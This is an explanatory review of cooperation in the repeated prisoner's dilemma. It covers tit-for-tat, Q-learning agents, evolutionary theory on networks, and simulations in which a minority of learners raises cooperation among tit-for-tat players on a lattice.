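# Can a minority of reinforcement-learning agents make tit-for-tat players cooperate more, and on which networks?

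## What game is played, and how do the two kinds of agent choose their moves?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. It is the standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can leave a player better off, because each can respond to what the other did before. The best-known rule for responding is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. A reinforcement-learning agent instead tries moves, records the rewards that follow, and shifts toward the moves that have earned more.

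Some simulations put both kinds of agent on one network. For example, a network might start with a hundred agents, each linked to a few neighbours and all playing tit-for-tat. Learners, which choose their moves by reinforcement learning, then replace five of them for the whole run. The other ninety-five are reciprocators: they follow a fixed rule that answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Their rule stays the same, but the moves they respond to have changed. If the learners discover that cooperating with players who retaliate earns them more, the reciprocators might end up cooperating more. They might also cooperate less, or as much as before. The outcome depends on some details of the simulation, starting with the payoffs.

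### One round

Each player picks cooperation (C) or defection (D) without seeing the other's choice. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, set the payoffs so that a single number r, between 0 and 1, controls the temptation to defect:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 1 | S = −r |
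| **Defect** | T = 1 + r | P = 0 |

R, S, T and P traditionally stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S, which holds for any r above 0. Most definitions also require that 2R > T + S, so that two players can't beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. This holds too, since 2R = 2 and T + S = 1.

The table can be read more simply as a game in which a player who cooperates gives up r (the cost, c) so that the other player receives 1 + r (the benefit, b). If both cooperate, each gets (1 + r) − r = 1. If only one does, that player loses r and the other gains 1 + r. If neither does, both get 0. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* presents this game as the most basic model of reciprocity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the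 example of Bill, who owns a blue cap but would prefer a red one, and Rose, who owns a red cap but would prefer a blue one. Each must decide independently whether to give their cap to the other.

In games of this sort, a player gains exactly r by defecting instead of cooperating, whatever the other player does. The ratio of cooperation's cost to its benefit is r/(1 + r). At r = 0.1, the value in most of the lattice simulations, a cooperator gives the other player 11 times what it gives up. Even as r approaches 1, the cost is no more than half the benefit, so these payoffs leave out the harshest dilemmas.

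Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, fix the benefit at five times the cost, which corresponds to r = 0.25. They also shift and rescale the payoffs to suit their neural networks, which doesn't change which outcomes a player prefers. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, use the same payoff table as Sheng and colleagues, but they write b for the dilemma strength r rather than the benefit.

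### Many rounds, and tit-for-tat

Repeating the game doesn't by itself sustain cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, they both defect in it because no later round can be affected. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't change what happens in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Because this argument depends on a known last round, theorists usually avoid having one by letting the game continue after each round with some fixed probability, or by having players discount later payoffs by a constant factor. The mathematics is nearly the same either way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average.

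Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It won both, the second against entrants who had seen the results of the first. Its reputation has since slipped a little. In a rerun in the 2000s that closely followed Axelrod's design, it came fourteenth out of fifty. The rule depends only on the opponent's previous move. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out that it can never finish a match ahead of its opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has defected. It earned its tournament points by cooperating with many different opponents.

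When two tit-for-tat players meet, each copies the other's previous move. If both start with C, they cooperate for ever, and if both start with D, they defect for ever. If one starts with C and the other with D, they swap moves every round, so each alternately receives 1 + r and −r, an average of one half per round. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) describes how, without errors, the first moves determine which of these loops the players stay in.

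Tit-for-tat by definition starts by cooperating, but simulations often set the first moves by coin toss. A quarter of pairs then cooperate forever, a quarter defect forever, and in the other half each player alternates between cooperating and defecting. The cooperation level, the share of moves in a round that are cooperative, averages 0.5.

Errors change this more than one might expect. Suppose each intended move comes out as its opposite with a small probability e, the same for both moves. If the other player cooperated last round with probability p, this player now cooperates with probability

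(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

So the gap between the probability of cooperation and one half is multiplied by 1 − 2e every round. With e = 0.01, two players who begin in full cooperation each cooperate with probability about 0.57 after a hundred rounds and almost 0.5 after three hundred. In the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four states (CC, CD, DC and DD).

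Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, work out the payoffs with a four-state Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. With e exactly zero and a cooperative start, each player earns b − c per round. With any e above zero, each earns (b − c)/2. Making the errors rarer doesn't soften the result; it only delays it, since the players need on the order of 1/e rounds to leave a loop. Two error-prone tit-for-tat players do no better over a long game than two players tossing coins. (Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections, is one of several repairs.)

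That result depends on the errors being symmetric. If cooperation fails with probability e₁ and defection fails with probability e₂, the same calculation gives a long-run cooperation level of e₂/(e₁ + e₂). Players who cooperate by mistake 3% of the time and defect by mistake 1% of the time settle at 0.75, even though at least 97% of their moves are copied. Tit-for-tat itself favors neither move, so a small but steady bias from another source can change the cooperation level a lot. Learners might supply such a bias, in either direction.

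### How a learner chooses

Most older models of cooperation on networks use imitation, in which an agent compares its payoff with its neighbours' and copies a neighbour that earned more. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent needs to know only its own reward. The usual method in this literature is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989.

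A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each state, meaning a situation the agent can recognise, and a column for each move. The entry Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward the agent will earn if it makes move a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. In the set-up of Sheng and colleagues, an agent has four neighbours, and its state consists of its own last move and the number of neighbours who cooperated last round. There are two possible moves and five possible numbers of cooperating neighbours (0 to 4), so the table has ten rows and two columns. Its twenty entries start as random numbers between 0 and 1.

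Each round then goes like this:

1. The learner finds the row for its current state.
2. It plays the move with the higher entry. In a small share ε of rounds, the exploration rate, it picks a move at random instead.
3. It collects its payoff and observes its new state, s′.
4. It revises the one entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [reward + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The bracket is a new estimate of the move's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the larger of the two entries in the new row. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves toward that estimate. Sheng and colleagues use α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, as do Ku and colleagues. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten rounds away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. At ε = 0.01, a learner goes against its own table in about one round in two hundred, because half of its random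 picks match the table's choice.

Here is one update, with r = 0.1. A learner cooperated last round, and so did three of its four neighbours. The row for that state holds 0.4 under C and 0.6 under D, so the learner defects. The same three neighbours cooperate again and the fourth defects, which gives a reward of 3 × 1.1 + 0 = 3.3. The new state is "I defected, three neighbours cooperated", and suppose the better entry in that row is 0.8. The entry for defecting becomes

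0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (3.3 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.54 + 0.402 = 0.942.

So the estimated value of defecting has risen from 0.6. Defecting did give a higher payoff this round, since cooperating would have brought 3 × 1 − 0.1 = 2.9. With four neighbours, defecting always brings 4r more than cooperating in the current round, or 0.4 here, because the neighbours have already fixed their moves.

If those neighbours are reciprocators, some of them defect in response. The learner then has fewer cooperating neighbours and earns less, and the Q-values for those states come to reflect the lower payoffs. Those values affect the Q-value of the original defection only through the term γ · max Q(s′, a′). With γ = 0, this term disappears and the learner considers only the current round, where defection always earns 4r more than cooperation.

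Learning these values also takes a while. Unbroken mutual cooperation with four neighbours is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 + … = 40, while unbroken mutual defection is worth 0. Entries that start below 1 are far from 40, and each visit moves one entry only a tenth of the way to an estimate that is itself still wrong. This is one reason the simulations run to two million rounds. It also fits a result that Zheng and colleagues review, that cooperation between two learners was highest when old experience faded slowly (small α) and future payoffs counted for a lot (large γ).

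Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The world must respond to the agent according to fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and move. The agent must try every move in every state infinitely often. The learning rate must shrink over time, slowly enough that the sum of the rates is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

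A single learner facing a single tit-for-tat player comes close to meeting these conditions, because the opponent's next move is the learner's last one, which the state can record. On a network, convergence is no longer guaranteed. The learning rate stays at 0.1, and the learner's neighbours respond to neighbours of their own, whom the learner can't see. When several agents learn at once, each also keeps changing the environment the others are learning from, a difficulty Son and colleagues stress. Q-learning may still work on networks, but one has to run the simulation to find out, and a different learning rate or definition of the state could change the result.

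Ku and colleagues leave the agent's own last move out of the state and use the average payoff per neighbour, whereas Sheng and colleagues use the total. Son and colleagues use deep Q-learning, replacing the table with a small neural network that receives the opponent's last move.

### The networks, and tit-for-tat with several neighbours

An agent's degree is its number of neighbours. Six kinds of network come up in this literature:

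- **Ring.** The agents stand in a circle, and in the simplest version each has one neighbour on either side.
- **Square lattice.** The agents sit on a grid with four neighbours each. The edges wrap around, so nobody lives on a border.
- **Random (Erdős–Rényi).** Every pair of agents has the same probability of a link, so degrees vary by chance.
- **Small-world (Watts–Strogatz).** One begins with a regular network, in the study by Son and colleagues one with four links per agent, and rewires some links at random. A few long-range shortcuts bring distant agents close together.
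- **Scale-free (Barabási–Albert).** The network grows one agent at a time, and newcomers link preferentially to agents that already have many links. The result is a few hubs and a lot of agents with few neighbours.
- **Complete.** Everybody is everybody's neighbour.

With a hundred agents, the choice of network limits how many of the ninety-five reciprocators can be direct neighbours of the five learners. At most ten can be on a simple ring and at most twenty on a square lattice, while on a complete network all ninety-five are.

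Tit-for-tat is a rule for two players, so it must be adapted for an agent with four neighbours who have just made different moves. Under *per-neighbour tit-for-tat*, the agent plays each neighbour's last move back to that neighbour, so it may cooperate with one and defect against another in the same round. Each link between two such agents is then a separate two-player game. Under *copying tit-for-tat*, the agent picks one neighbour at random and plays that neighbour's last move against all its neighbours.

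The step-by-step procedure in Sheng and colleagues' paper uses the copying version of tit-for-tat, although their description of players repeating what their neighbours did to them sounds like the per-neighbour version. Under the copying version, one neighbour's defection can lead an agent to defect against another neighbour who has always cooperated. A cooperative move can likewise spread to agents who never played against the one who first made it.

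### More cooperation than what?

If the hundred tit-for-tat players all start by cooperating and make no errors, the cooperation level stays at 1 under either version of the rule. Five learners can't raise it, but they can lower it while they learn.

If the same hundred agents choose their first moves by coin toss, the cooperation level starts at about 0.5 and has no tendency to rise or fall. Under per-neighbour tit-for-tat, every pair swaps moves each round, so the number of cooperative moves in the population never changes. Under copying tit-for-tat, if all agents have the same degree, each agent's move is copied by one neighbour per round on average, so the expected level stays where it began. Sheng and colleagues report a level of about 0.5 for their all-tit-for-tat lattice because they started it at about 0.5. Had they started it at 0.2, the baseline for comparison would have been about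 0.2.

When a simulation with no errors among the reciprocators shows cooperation rising from one half to nearly 1, it starts at one half because the experimenter chose the first moves at random. The rise is real, but it is a recovery from a bad start that tit-for-tat would not have had in Axelrod's tournaments, where it opened by cooperating. Symmetric errors give a more robust baseline because they bring cooperation to 0.5 from any start, and reciprocators that sometimes make errors are arguably more realistic. But a simulation can show an improvement over that baseline only if the reciprocators keep making errors after the learners arrive.

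In a small population, such as a hundred error-free copiers on a complete network, chance eventually leads all the agents to cooperate or all of them to defect. If their first moves are decided by coin toss, the two outcomes are equally likely. The cooperation rate of 0.5 is then an average over many runs, and a single run that ends in full cooperation may be due to chance alone.

If the five learners always cooperate and the other ninety-five agents stay at 0.5, the population's cooperation level rises to 0.525 without any reciprocator changing its behaviour. The cooperation level of the ninety-five therefore has to be measured separately. A good control would replace the five learners with agents that cooperate unconditionally. If the ninety-five respond just as strongly to those agents, then steady cooperation from five agents is enough to raise cooperation in the rest, and learning matters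 only as one way of producing it.

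## What does evolutionary theory say about reciprocators on networks?

Most of the theory about tit-for-tat in populations is about whether it becomes more common when agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs or imitate neighbours who earned more. In the example with five learners and ninety-five reciprocators, nobody changes rule, so only the reciprocators' rate of cooperation can change.

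The share of reciprocators and the cooperation level can change independently. If a hundred tit-for-tat players all start by defecting, they defect forever, so the cooperation level is 0 even though everyone is a reciprocator. If all hundred are cooperating and fifty of them switch to unconditional cooperation, the share of reciprocators halves but the cooperation level stays at 1. So a proof that tit-for-tat drives out defectors doesn't show whether a fixed group of tit-for-tat players will cooperate more once there are learners among them.

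The evolutionary results are still useful because they indicate which kinds of reciprocator could have survived, and because the models in which a few players never change are fairly close to the case of a few learners among copiers.

### Tournaments and clusters

In Axelrod's first tournament, game theorists submitted programs, and each program played hundreds of rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the top eight places went to the eight programs that never defected first. Tit-for-tat won this tournament and the second, which had sixty-three entrants. Axelrod attributed its wins to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives after one round, and opponents can easily see what it is doing.

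Later work suggests that tit-for-tat's wins depended on the tournament format. When researchers split the first tournament's entrants into random groups and had the group winners play a final, the programs that had originally come second and sixth did considerably better than tit-for-tat. In the rerun where tit-for-tat came fourteenth, a program named Adaptive Pavlov won. It played tit-for-tat for six rounds, used the opponent's replies to guess which well-known strategy it was facing, and then switched to a good response to that strategy.

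In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton examined how reciprocity could start in a population of defectors. Suppose a match continues after each round with probability w. A lone tit-for-tat player cooperates once with each defector, loses c, and defects from then on. The defectors earn 0 from one another, so the tit-for-tat player does worse than they do and dies out.

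A small cluster can do better. Let p be the share of a tit-for-tat player's matches that are with other tit-for-tat players. Each of those matches brings (b − c)/(1 − w) on average, and each match with a defector brings −c. If the cluster is a tiny part of the population, defectors almost always meet defectors and earn about 0. Tit-for-tat then spreads if

p · (b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − p) · c > 0, or p > c(1 − w)/(b − wc).

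At r = 0.1 and w = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 10 each from a match, and each loses 0.1 in a match with a defector, so the cluster needs only about 1% of its matches to be between its own members. At r = 1, the harshest case these payoffs allow, it needs 9%. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the same calculation gives 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

Once tit-for-tat has taken over, a lone defector earns b from each match while everyone else earns (b − c)/(1 − w). Defectors therefore can't invade if w is greater than c/b. At r = 0.1 this threshold is 1/11, so matches that average slightly more than one round are enough.

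These results apply to ordinary two-player tit-for-tat, which on a network means the per-neighbour version. They also assume that cluster members cooperate with one another from the first move and never make mistakes. In the theory, reciprocators who already cooperate perfectly become more numerous, whereas in the simulations with learners, the reciprocators start out cooperating only half the time.

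### More forgiving rules

Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund looked for rules that handle them better. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), each strategy consists mainly of two probabilities. A player cooperates with probability p if the other player cooperated last round, and with probability q if the other defected. Always defecting is p = q = 0, and tit-for-tat is p = 1, q = 0. Generous tit-for-tat keeps p at 1, or very close to it, and raises q, so it sometimes cooperates after a defection.

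Nowak and Sigmund started with a hundred random strategies and let each one's share of the population grow with its payoff. *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies*, a university lecture on this work, repeats the simulation with 225 strategies spaced evenly over the possible values of p and q. Defectors do well at first by exploiting unconditional cooperators, then run out of players to exploit. Strategies close to tit-for-tat spread next. More and more generous variants then replace them until q reaches a certain value.

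That value is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With Axelrod's payoffs it is 1/3, so the best rule forgives one defection in three. With a benefit b and a cost c, both expressions reduce to 1 − c/b. Against a player who forgives with probability q, always defecting earns qb per round on average and always cooperating earns b − c, so always defecting earns more once q exceeds 1 − c/b.

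In terms of r, the best forgiveness is 1/(1 + r). At r = 0.1 it comes to 0.91. With the payoffs of most of the lattice simulations, then, the evolutionary favourite among these rules would forgive ten defections out of eleven, and the plain tit-for-tat in those simulations is a much stricter rule than this kind of selection would produce. (With Axelrod's payoffs on a two-dimensional lattice, rules that forgive more than a third of defections do better still.)

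Forgiveness also raises cooperation among a fixed set of reciprocators. If two players each cooperate with probability p after the other cooperates and q after the other defects, their cooperation level settles at q/(1 − p + q). When 1% of moves are flipped, two players who forgive a third of defections settle at about 0.97, compared with 0.5 for two plain tit-for-tat players. Two who forgive 91% settle at about 0.99. Learners could therefore add very little cooperation to a population of generous reciprocators.

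Evolution doesn't always stop at the generous rule. If the population has no strategy close enough to the best one, defectors can invade again, and the cycle restarts. Variety can also help cooperation directly. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that at intermediate mutation rates, populations stay diverse enough to destabilize all-out defection while cooperation remains stable.

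A year later, in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund found a rule that often did better than both tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat. A player using this rule repeats its last move after receiving one of the two higher payoffs, T or R, and switches after receiving P or S.

Suppose two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. That player gets T and so defects again, while the other gets S and switches to defection. Both now receive P, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. Two tit-for-tat players would instead take turns defecting until another error occurred.

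Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits unconditional cooperators, because after one accidental defection it gets T and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from slowly taking over and then being exploited by defectors. The rule's weakness is that it cooperates every second round against a steady defector. A lone defector among such players averages b/2, while they average b − c with each other, so the rule resists invasion by defectors as long as b > 2c. With the payoffs used here, that is true for any r below 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule does poorly where many players defect unconditionally or move at random.

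### How a network protects cooperators

Cooperation can survive on a network even if nobody reciprocates. In *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992), Nowak and Robert May placed unconditional cooperators and defectors on a square lattice. After each round, every agent copied the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* describes this as the pioneering demonstration that cooperation can survive on a lattice where each player interacts with only four or eight neighbours.

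Nowak and May used slightly simpler payoffs, but the same mechanism works with those from the previous section. On a large lattice where each agent has four neighbours and r = 0.1, a single defector among cooperators earns 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. This is more than any cooperator earns, so its four neighbours copy it. The five defectors now form a plus sign. The middle one earns nothing, and the four at the tips earn 3 × 1.1 = 3.3 each. The cooperators next to the tips earn less than that, but each also has a neighbour farther out who is surrounded by cooperators and earns 4. They copy that neighbour and keep cooperating, so defection stops at five agents.

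At r = 0.5 the tips would earn 4.5, and defection would keep spreading. The threshold is b = 4c, where a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns the same as a defector with three cooperating neighbours (4(b − c) = 3b).

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), arrived at the same number by a very different route, and for networks in general. In their model a random agent dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness. Selection favours cooperation under this death–birth updating if

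b/c > k,

where k is the degree. Consider a cooperator and a defector who are both next to the empty place. Because cooperators descend from cooperators nearby, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector does. That neighbour is worth b. Cooperating with all k neighbours costs kc. The cooperator comes out ahead if b > kc.

On a square lattice the condition is r < 1/3, which r = 0.1 easily meets. But the rule depends on how agents update. If a random agent either keeps its strategy or imitates a neighbour in proportion to fitness, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2, or r < 1/5 on the lattice. With four neighbours, the ratio of 5 that Son and colleagues use would meet the death–birth condition but not the imitation condition. If the death–birth order is reversed, so that a fit agent reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never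 favours cooperators, because only the payoffs of agents at the border between cooperators and defectors matter, and cooperators there always do worse.

Ohtsuki and colleagues say that selection "favours" cooperation if a single cooperator's descendants have more than a 1/N chance of taking over the population, the chance if payoffs made no difference. With a hundred agents, that is 1%. Their derivation assumes that the game contributes only a little to fitness (weak selection) and that the population is much larger than k. So b/c > k may mean only that a lone cooperator takes over slightly more than 1% of the time, and it doesn't predict a cooperation level. Their simulations, with 100 and 500 agents and a million runs per estimate, suggest that the condition is necessary but not quite sufficient, with the largest departures from it on irregular networks that have many links.

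*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends this kind of result to networks whose links differ in strength, provided that every agent's link strengths add up to the same total. An "effective degree" replaces k.

Under strong selection, where payoffs largely decide who gets imitated, the shape of the network matters as well as the number of links. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco showed in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005) that cooperation survives much better on scale-free networks. The usual explanation is that a cooperating hub earns a lot, so its neighbours imitate it, and it then earns even more because they cooperate. A defecting hub also earns a lot at first, but its income disappears as its neighbours imitate it. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* cites this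 result and the b/c > k rule as two independent demonstrations that sparse networks make cooperators competitive.

In all of these forms, network reciprocity works because clustered cooperators earn more and others copy them. Reciprocators with a fixed rule don't respond to anyone's earnings. If a simulation with fixed reciprocators gives different results on a lattice and on a scale-free network, either the learners' own earnings account for the difference or something other than network reciprocity does.

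### Tit-for-tat and network structure together

Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, found that tit-for-tat could invade a population of defectors on a lattice where each player played the repeated game with its nearest neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs*, worked out the general conditions for networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours. Each link in their model is its own repeated game, so a tit-for-tat player responds to each neighbour separately.

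The table gives the benefit-to-cost ratio above which a single tit-for-tat player among defectors has a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant would. "Well-mixed" means everyone meets everyone.

| Probability of another round | Death–birth, 3 neighbours | Death–birth, 10 neighbours | Birth–death, 3 neighbours | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 7.21 | 21.25 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 3.25 | 4 |
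| 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.33 |

Under death–birth updating, the network matters a great deal when matches are short but hardly at all when they are long, because repetition alone is then enough to support cooperation. Matches in the Q-learning simulations are extremely long, since the same neighbours can meet for two million rounds. If those agents used imitation to choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection, the theory would predict only a small role for the network.

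Under birth–death updating, a sparse network makes it easier for tit-for-tat to invade but harder for it to resist defectors once established. With three neighbours per player and a 50% chance of another round, established tit-for-tat resists defectors only if the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is above 2.5, compared with 2 in a well-mixed population. Under death–birth updating, the threshold is 1.55.

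In a well-mixed population, where everyone meets everyone, defectors always have the advantage if tit-for-tat players are rare enough, but on a network selection can favour tit-for-tat at every frequency. Under death–birth updating with w = 0.9, this requires a ratio of 1.15 with three neighbours and 10.81 with a hundred.

Ohtsuki and Nowak then add errors, assuming that people make more mistakes when they have more partners to track. If the error rate reaches one in four at ten neighbours, a lone tit-for-tat player in an endless game under death–birth updating needs a ratio of 1.29 with three neighbours, 2.79 with ten and 23.5 with a hundred. So even with endless repetition, reciprocity between pairs works well only if each player has few partners.

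### What people do

Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested testing their rule on people, and predicted more cooperation where people have fewer neighbours. In the largest early experiment, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2012), 1,229 people played on either a lattice or a scale-free network. Network structure had no effect on cooperation, which reached the same level on both networks and was comparable to the level other experiments had found in small or unstructured groups.

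This may be because participants responded to their neighbours' choices but apparently not to their earnings. They were more likely to cooperate if many neighbours had cooperated in the previous round and if they had done so themselves. A hub's high income can't spread cooperation if nobody responds to it, so the argument for scale-free networks fails.

Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, reported the opposite. They varied the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) and the number of neighbours (k) separately. Cooperation stayed high and stable when b/c was greater than k. It decayed when b/c was less than or equal to k, and also when the experimenters reshuffled the players between rounds. They argue that earlier experiments missed the effect because b/c was not greater than k in those experiments.

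That reconciles the results reasonably well, since comparing two network shapes can't show much if neither offers enough benefit per neighbour. It doesn't show that people cooperate for the reason in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, though. Reshuffling breaks up clusters of cooperators, but it also stops the same people from meeting again, so they can't reciprocate. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* points out that a fixed network guarantees another round with the same neighbours, and that having few neighbours makes it feasible to remember what each one did.

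The condition b/c > k could even come from reciprocity. A person who must make the same move toward all k neighbours loses kc per round by cooperating. If this keeps one extra neighbour cooperating, the person gains b, so cooperating is worthwhile when b > kc. The experiments by Rand and colleagues fit this account about as well as they fit the evolutionary one.

People in these experiments look more like reciprocators than like imitators of success. Their behaviour partly resembles copying tit-for-tat, in which an agent's probability of cooperating equals the share of its neighbours who cooperated last round. But people also take their own last move into account, and their probability of cooperating changes by less than the share of cooperating neighbours does.

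### Players who never change

The evolutionary models closest to a learning minority are those in which a few players, called zealots, always cooperate while everyone else imitates. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (Masuda, 2012) studies them in an infinite well-mixed population. At each step, a random player picks someone to imitate and is more likely to pick a player with a higher payoff. Players can imitate zealots, but zealots never change their own strategy.

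Let y be the number of zealots per ordinary player, and let σ, between 0 and 1, be the strength of selection, meaning how much payoffs influence who gets imitated. Masuda sets R = 1 and S = P = 0, so a cooperator who meets a defector loses nothing. All the ordinary players end up cooperating if

T ≤ 1 + y/σ.

With five zealots for every ninety-five ordinary players, y is 0.053. If the temptation T is 1.5 and selection is weak (σ = 0.1), the right-hand side is 1.53, so everyone eventually cooperates. At σ = 1, the right-hand side is only 1.05, and cooperation among the ordinary players settles at about 11%. If T is 2.5 and σ is 0.1, their cooperation settles at about 57%.

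Ordinary players do all this even though defection still earns them a higher payoff. At every step, some of them imitate zealots, but zealots never imitate them. If payoffs have little influence on who gets imitated, this one-way imitation outweighs the advantage of defection. Masuda cites experiments in which people failed to copy the most successful player about 30% of the time, which suggests that selection among humans is fairly weak, though not extremely so.

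The zealots don't have to be perfectly consistent. When Masuda let them act as ordinary imitators in 10% of their updates, the results hardly changed. The number of zealots mattered much more. This is encouraging for reinforcement learners, which explore and occasionally lapse.

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, asked whether cooperation suddenly takes over once the share of zealots passes a threshold. They measured cooperation only among the ordinary agents. In a well-mixed population of 10,000 with fairly strong selection, zealots had little effect in the prisoner's dilemma, even when they were a large part of the population. In the stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other's move, full cooperation appeared abruptly at about 15% zealots.

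Network structure changed the result in one case. In the prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 agents and six neighbours on average, scale-free networks showed a clear threshold at about 25% zealots. That result depends on how payoffs are counted. It came from adding up each agent's earnings over all its links, which gives hubs a large advantage, and the behaviour on scale-free networks changed when Cardillo and Masuda used the average per link instead. Zealots can also reduce cooperation. In the hawk–dove game, where the best reply to a cooperator is to defect and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, adding zealots under strong selection made the ordinary agents cooperate less, because there were more cooperators to exploit.

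A single round is a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice between playing tit-for-tat and always defecting over a long match is a stag hunt whenever w > c/b, because each strategy is then the better reply to itself. Abrupt thresholds might therefore appear among agents who choose between whole strategies, even though Cardillo and Masuda found none among well-mixed agents who choose single moves under the same imitation rule.

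Agents that play copying tit-for-tat ignore payoffs, which amounts to imitation with the strength of selection set to zero. At that setting in Masuda's model, any positive share of zealots eventually leads everyone to cooperate, whatever the temptation to defect. Five learners could have the same effect on ninety-five copiers, but only if they cooperated as steadily as zealots.

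## What happened when Q-learners were mixed with tit-for-tat players on a lattice?

A few agents who always cooperate can eventually turn a whole population of copiers into cooperators. Learners could do the same if they ended up cooperating almost as steadily, but the Q-learning rule doesn't ensure that they will. The main evidence that they do comes from simulations by Sheng and colleagues, published in *Chaos* in 2024. They call the learners catalysts because a small number can make the tit-for-tat players cooperate.

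### The set-up

Ten thousand agents sit on a 100-by-100 square lattice, each with four neighbours. The experimenters set the probability that each agent starts a run as a tit-for-tat player rather than a Q-learner. In the basic version, called structural mixing, agents keep their roles for the whole run.

The tit-for-tat players use the copying version of the rule, so each tit-for-tat neighbour of a learner copies that learner only one time in four. This makes retaliation against a learner that defects rather unreliable.

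The learners use the ten-state table and the learning settings described earlier, and r is 0.1 unless stated otherwise. Coin tosses decide all first moves, and the runs last up to two million rounds.

### How much cooperation each mixture produced

| Share of tit-for-tat players | Cooperation level |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| Above 80% | Close to 1 |
| 100% | About 0.5 |

Q-learners on their own cooperate less often than if they chose at random, while tit-for-tat players on their own stay at about the 50% that random choices would give. If mixing the two groups didn't change how either behaved, a population with equal numbers of each would cooperate about 40% of the time, but it cooperates 86% of the time. Cooperation keeps rising as the share of tit-for-tat players grows, and it is close to 100% even when very few learners remain. With no learners, it falls back to 50%.

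According to Zheng and colleagues, studies that mix two decision rules often find an optimal ratio that produces more cooperation than either rule alone. Here the best mixtures consist almost entirely of tit-for-tat players.

Mixing the two types also raises payoffs a lot. Every cooperative move takes r from one agent and gives another 1 + r, so it adds 1 to the population's total. With four neighbours, the average agent earns four times the cooperation level per round. This is about 1.2 with only learners, 2 with only tit-for-tat players and 3.4 with half of each, out of a possible 4.

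The learners' own moves alone can't explain the rise. Even if every learner always cooperated, the cooperation level in an even mix would be only 0.75 if the tit-for-tat players stayed at 0.5. Sheng and colleagues also tracked the two groups separately in runs with 25%, 50% and 75% tit-for-tat players. When learners were in the majority, the tit-for-tat players cooperated clearly more often than the learners did. The difference shrank as the share of tit-for-tat players grew.

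The first moves are random, however, so the simulations show learners raising cooperation in a population that began badly, not in one that opened with cooperation. In a version where agents could switch rules, cooperation fell slightly during the first hundred rounds before it began to rise.

The learners-only baseline is also uncertain. Sheng and colleagues' learners reached a cooperation level of 0.29 on their own, but those in *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reached 0.47 with the same lattice size, r, learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate.

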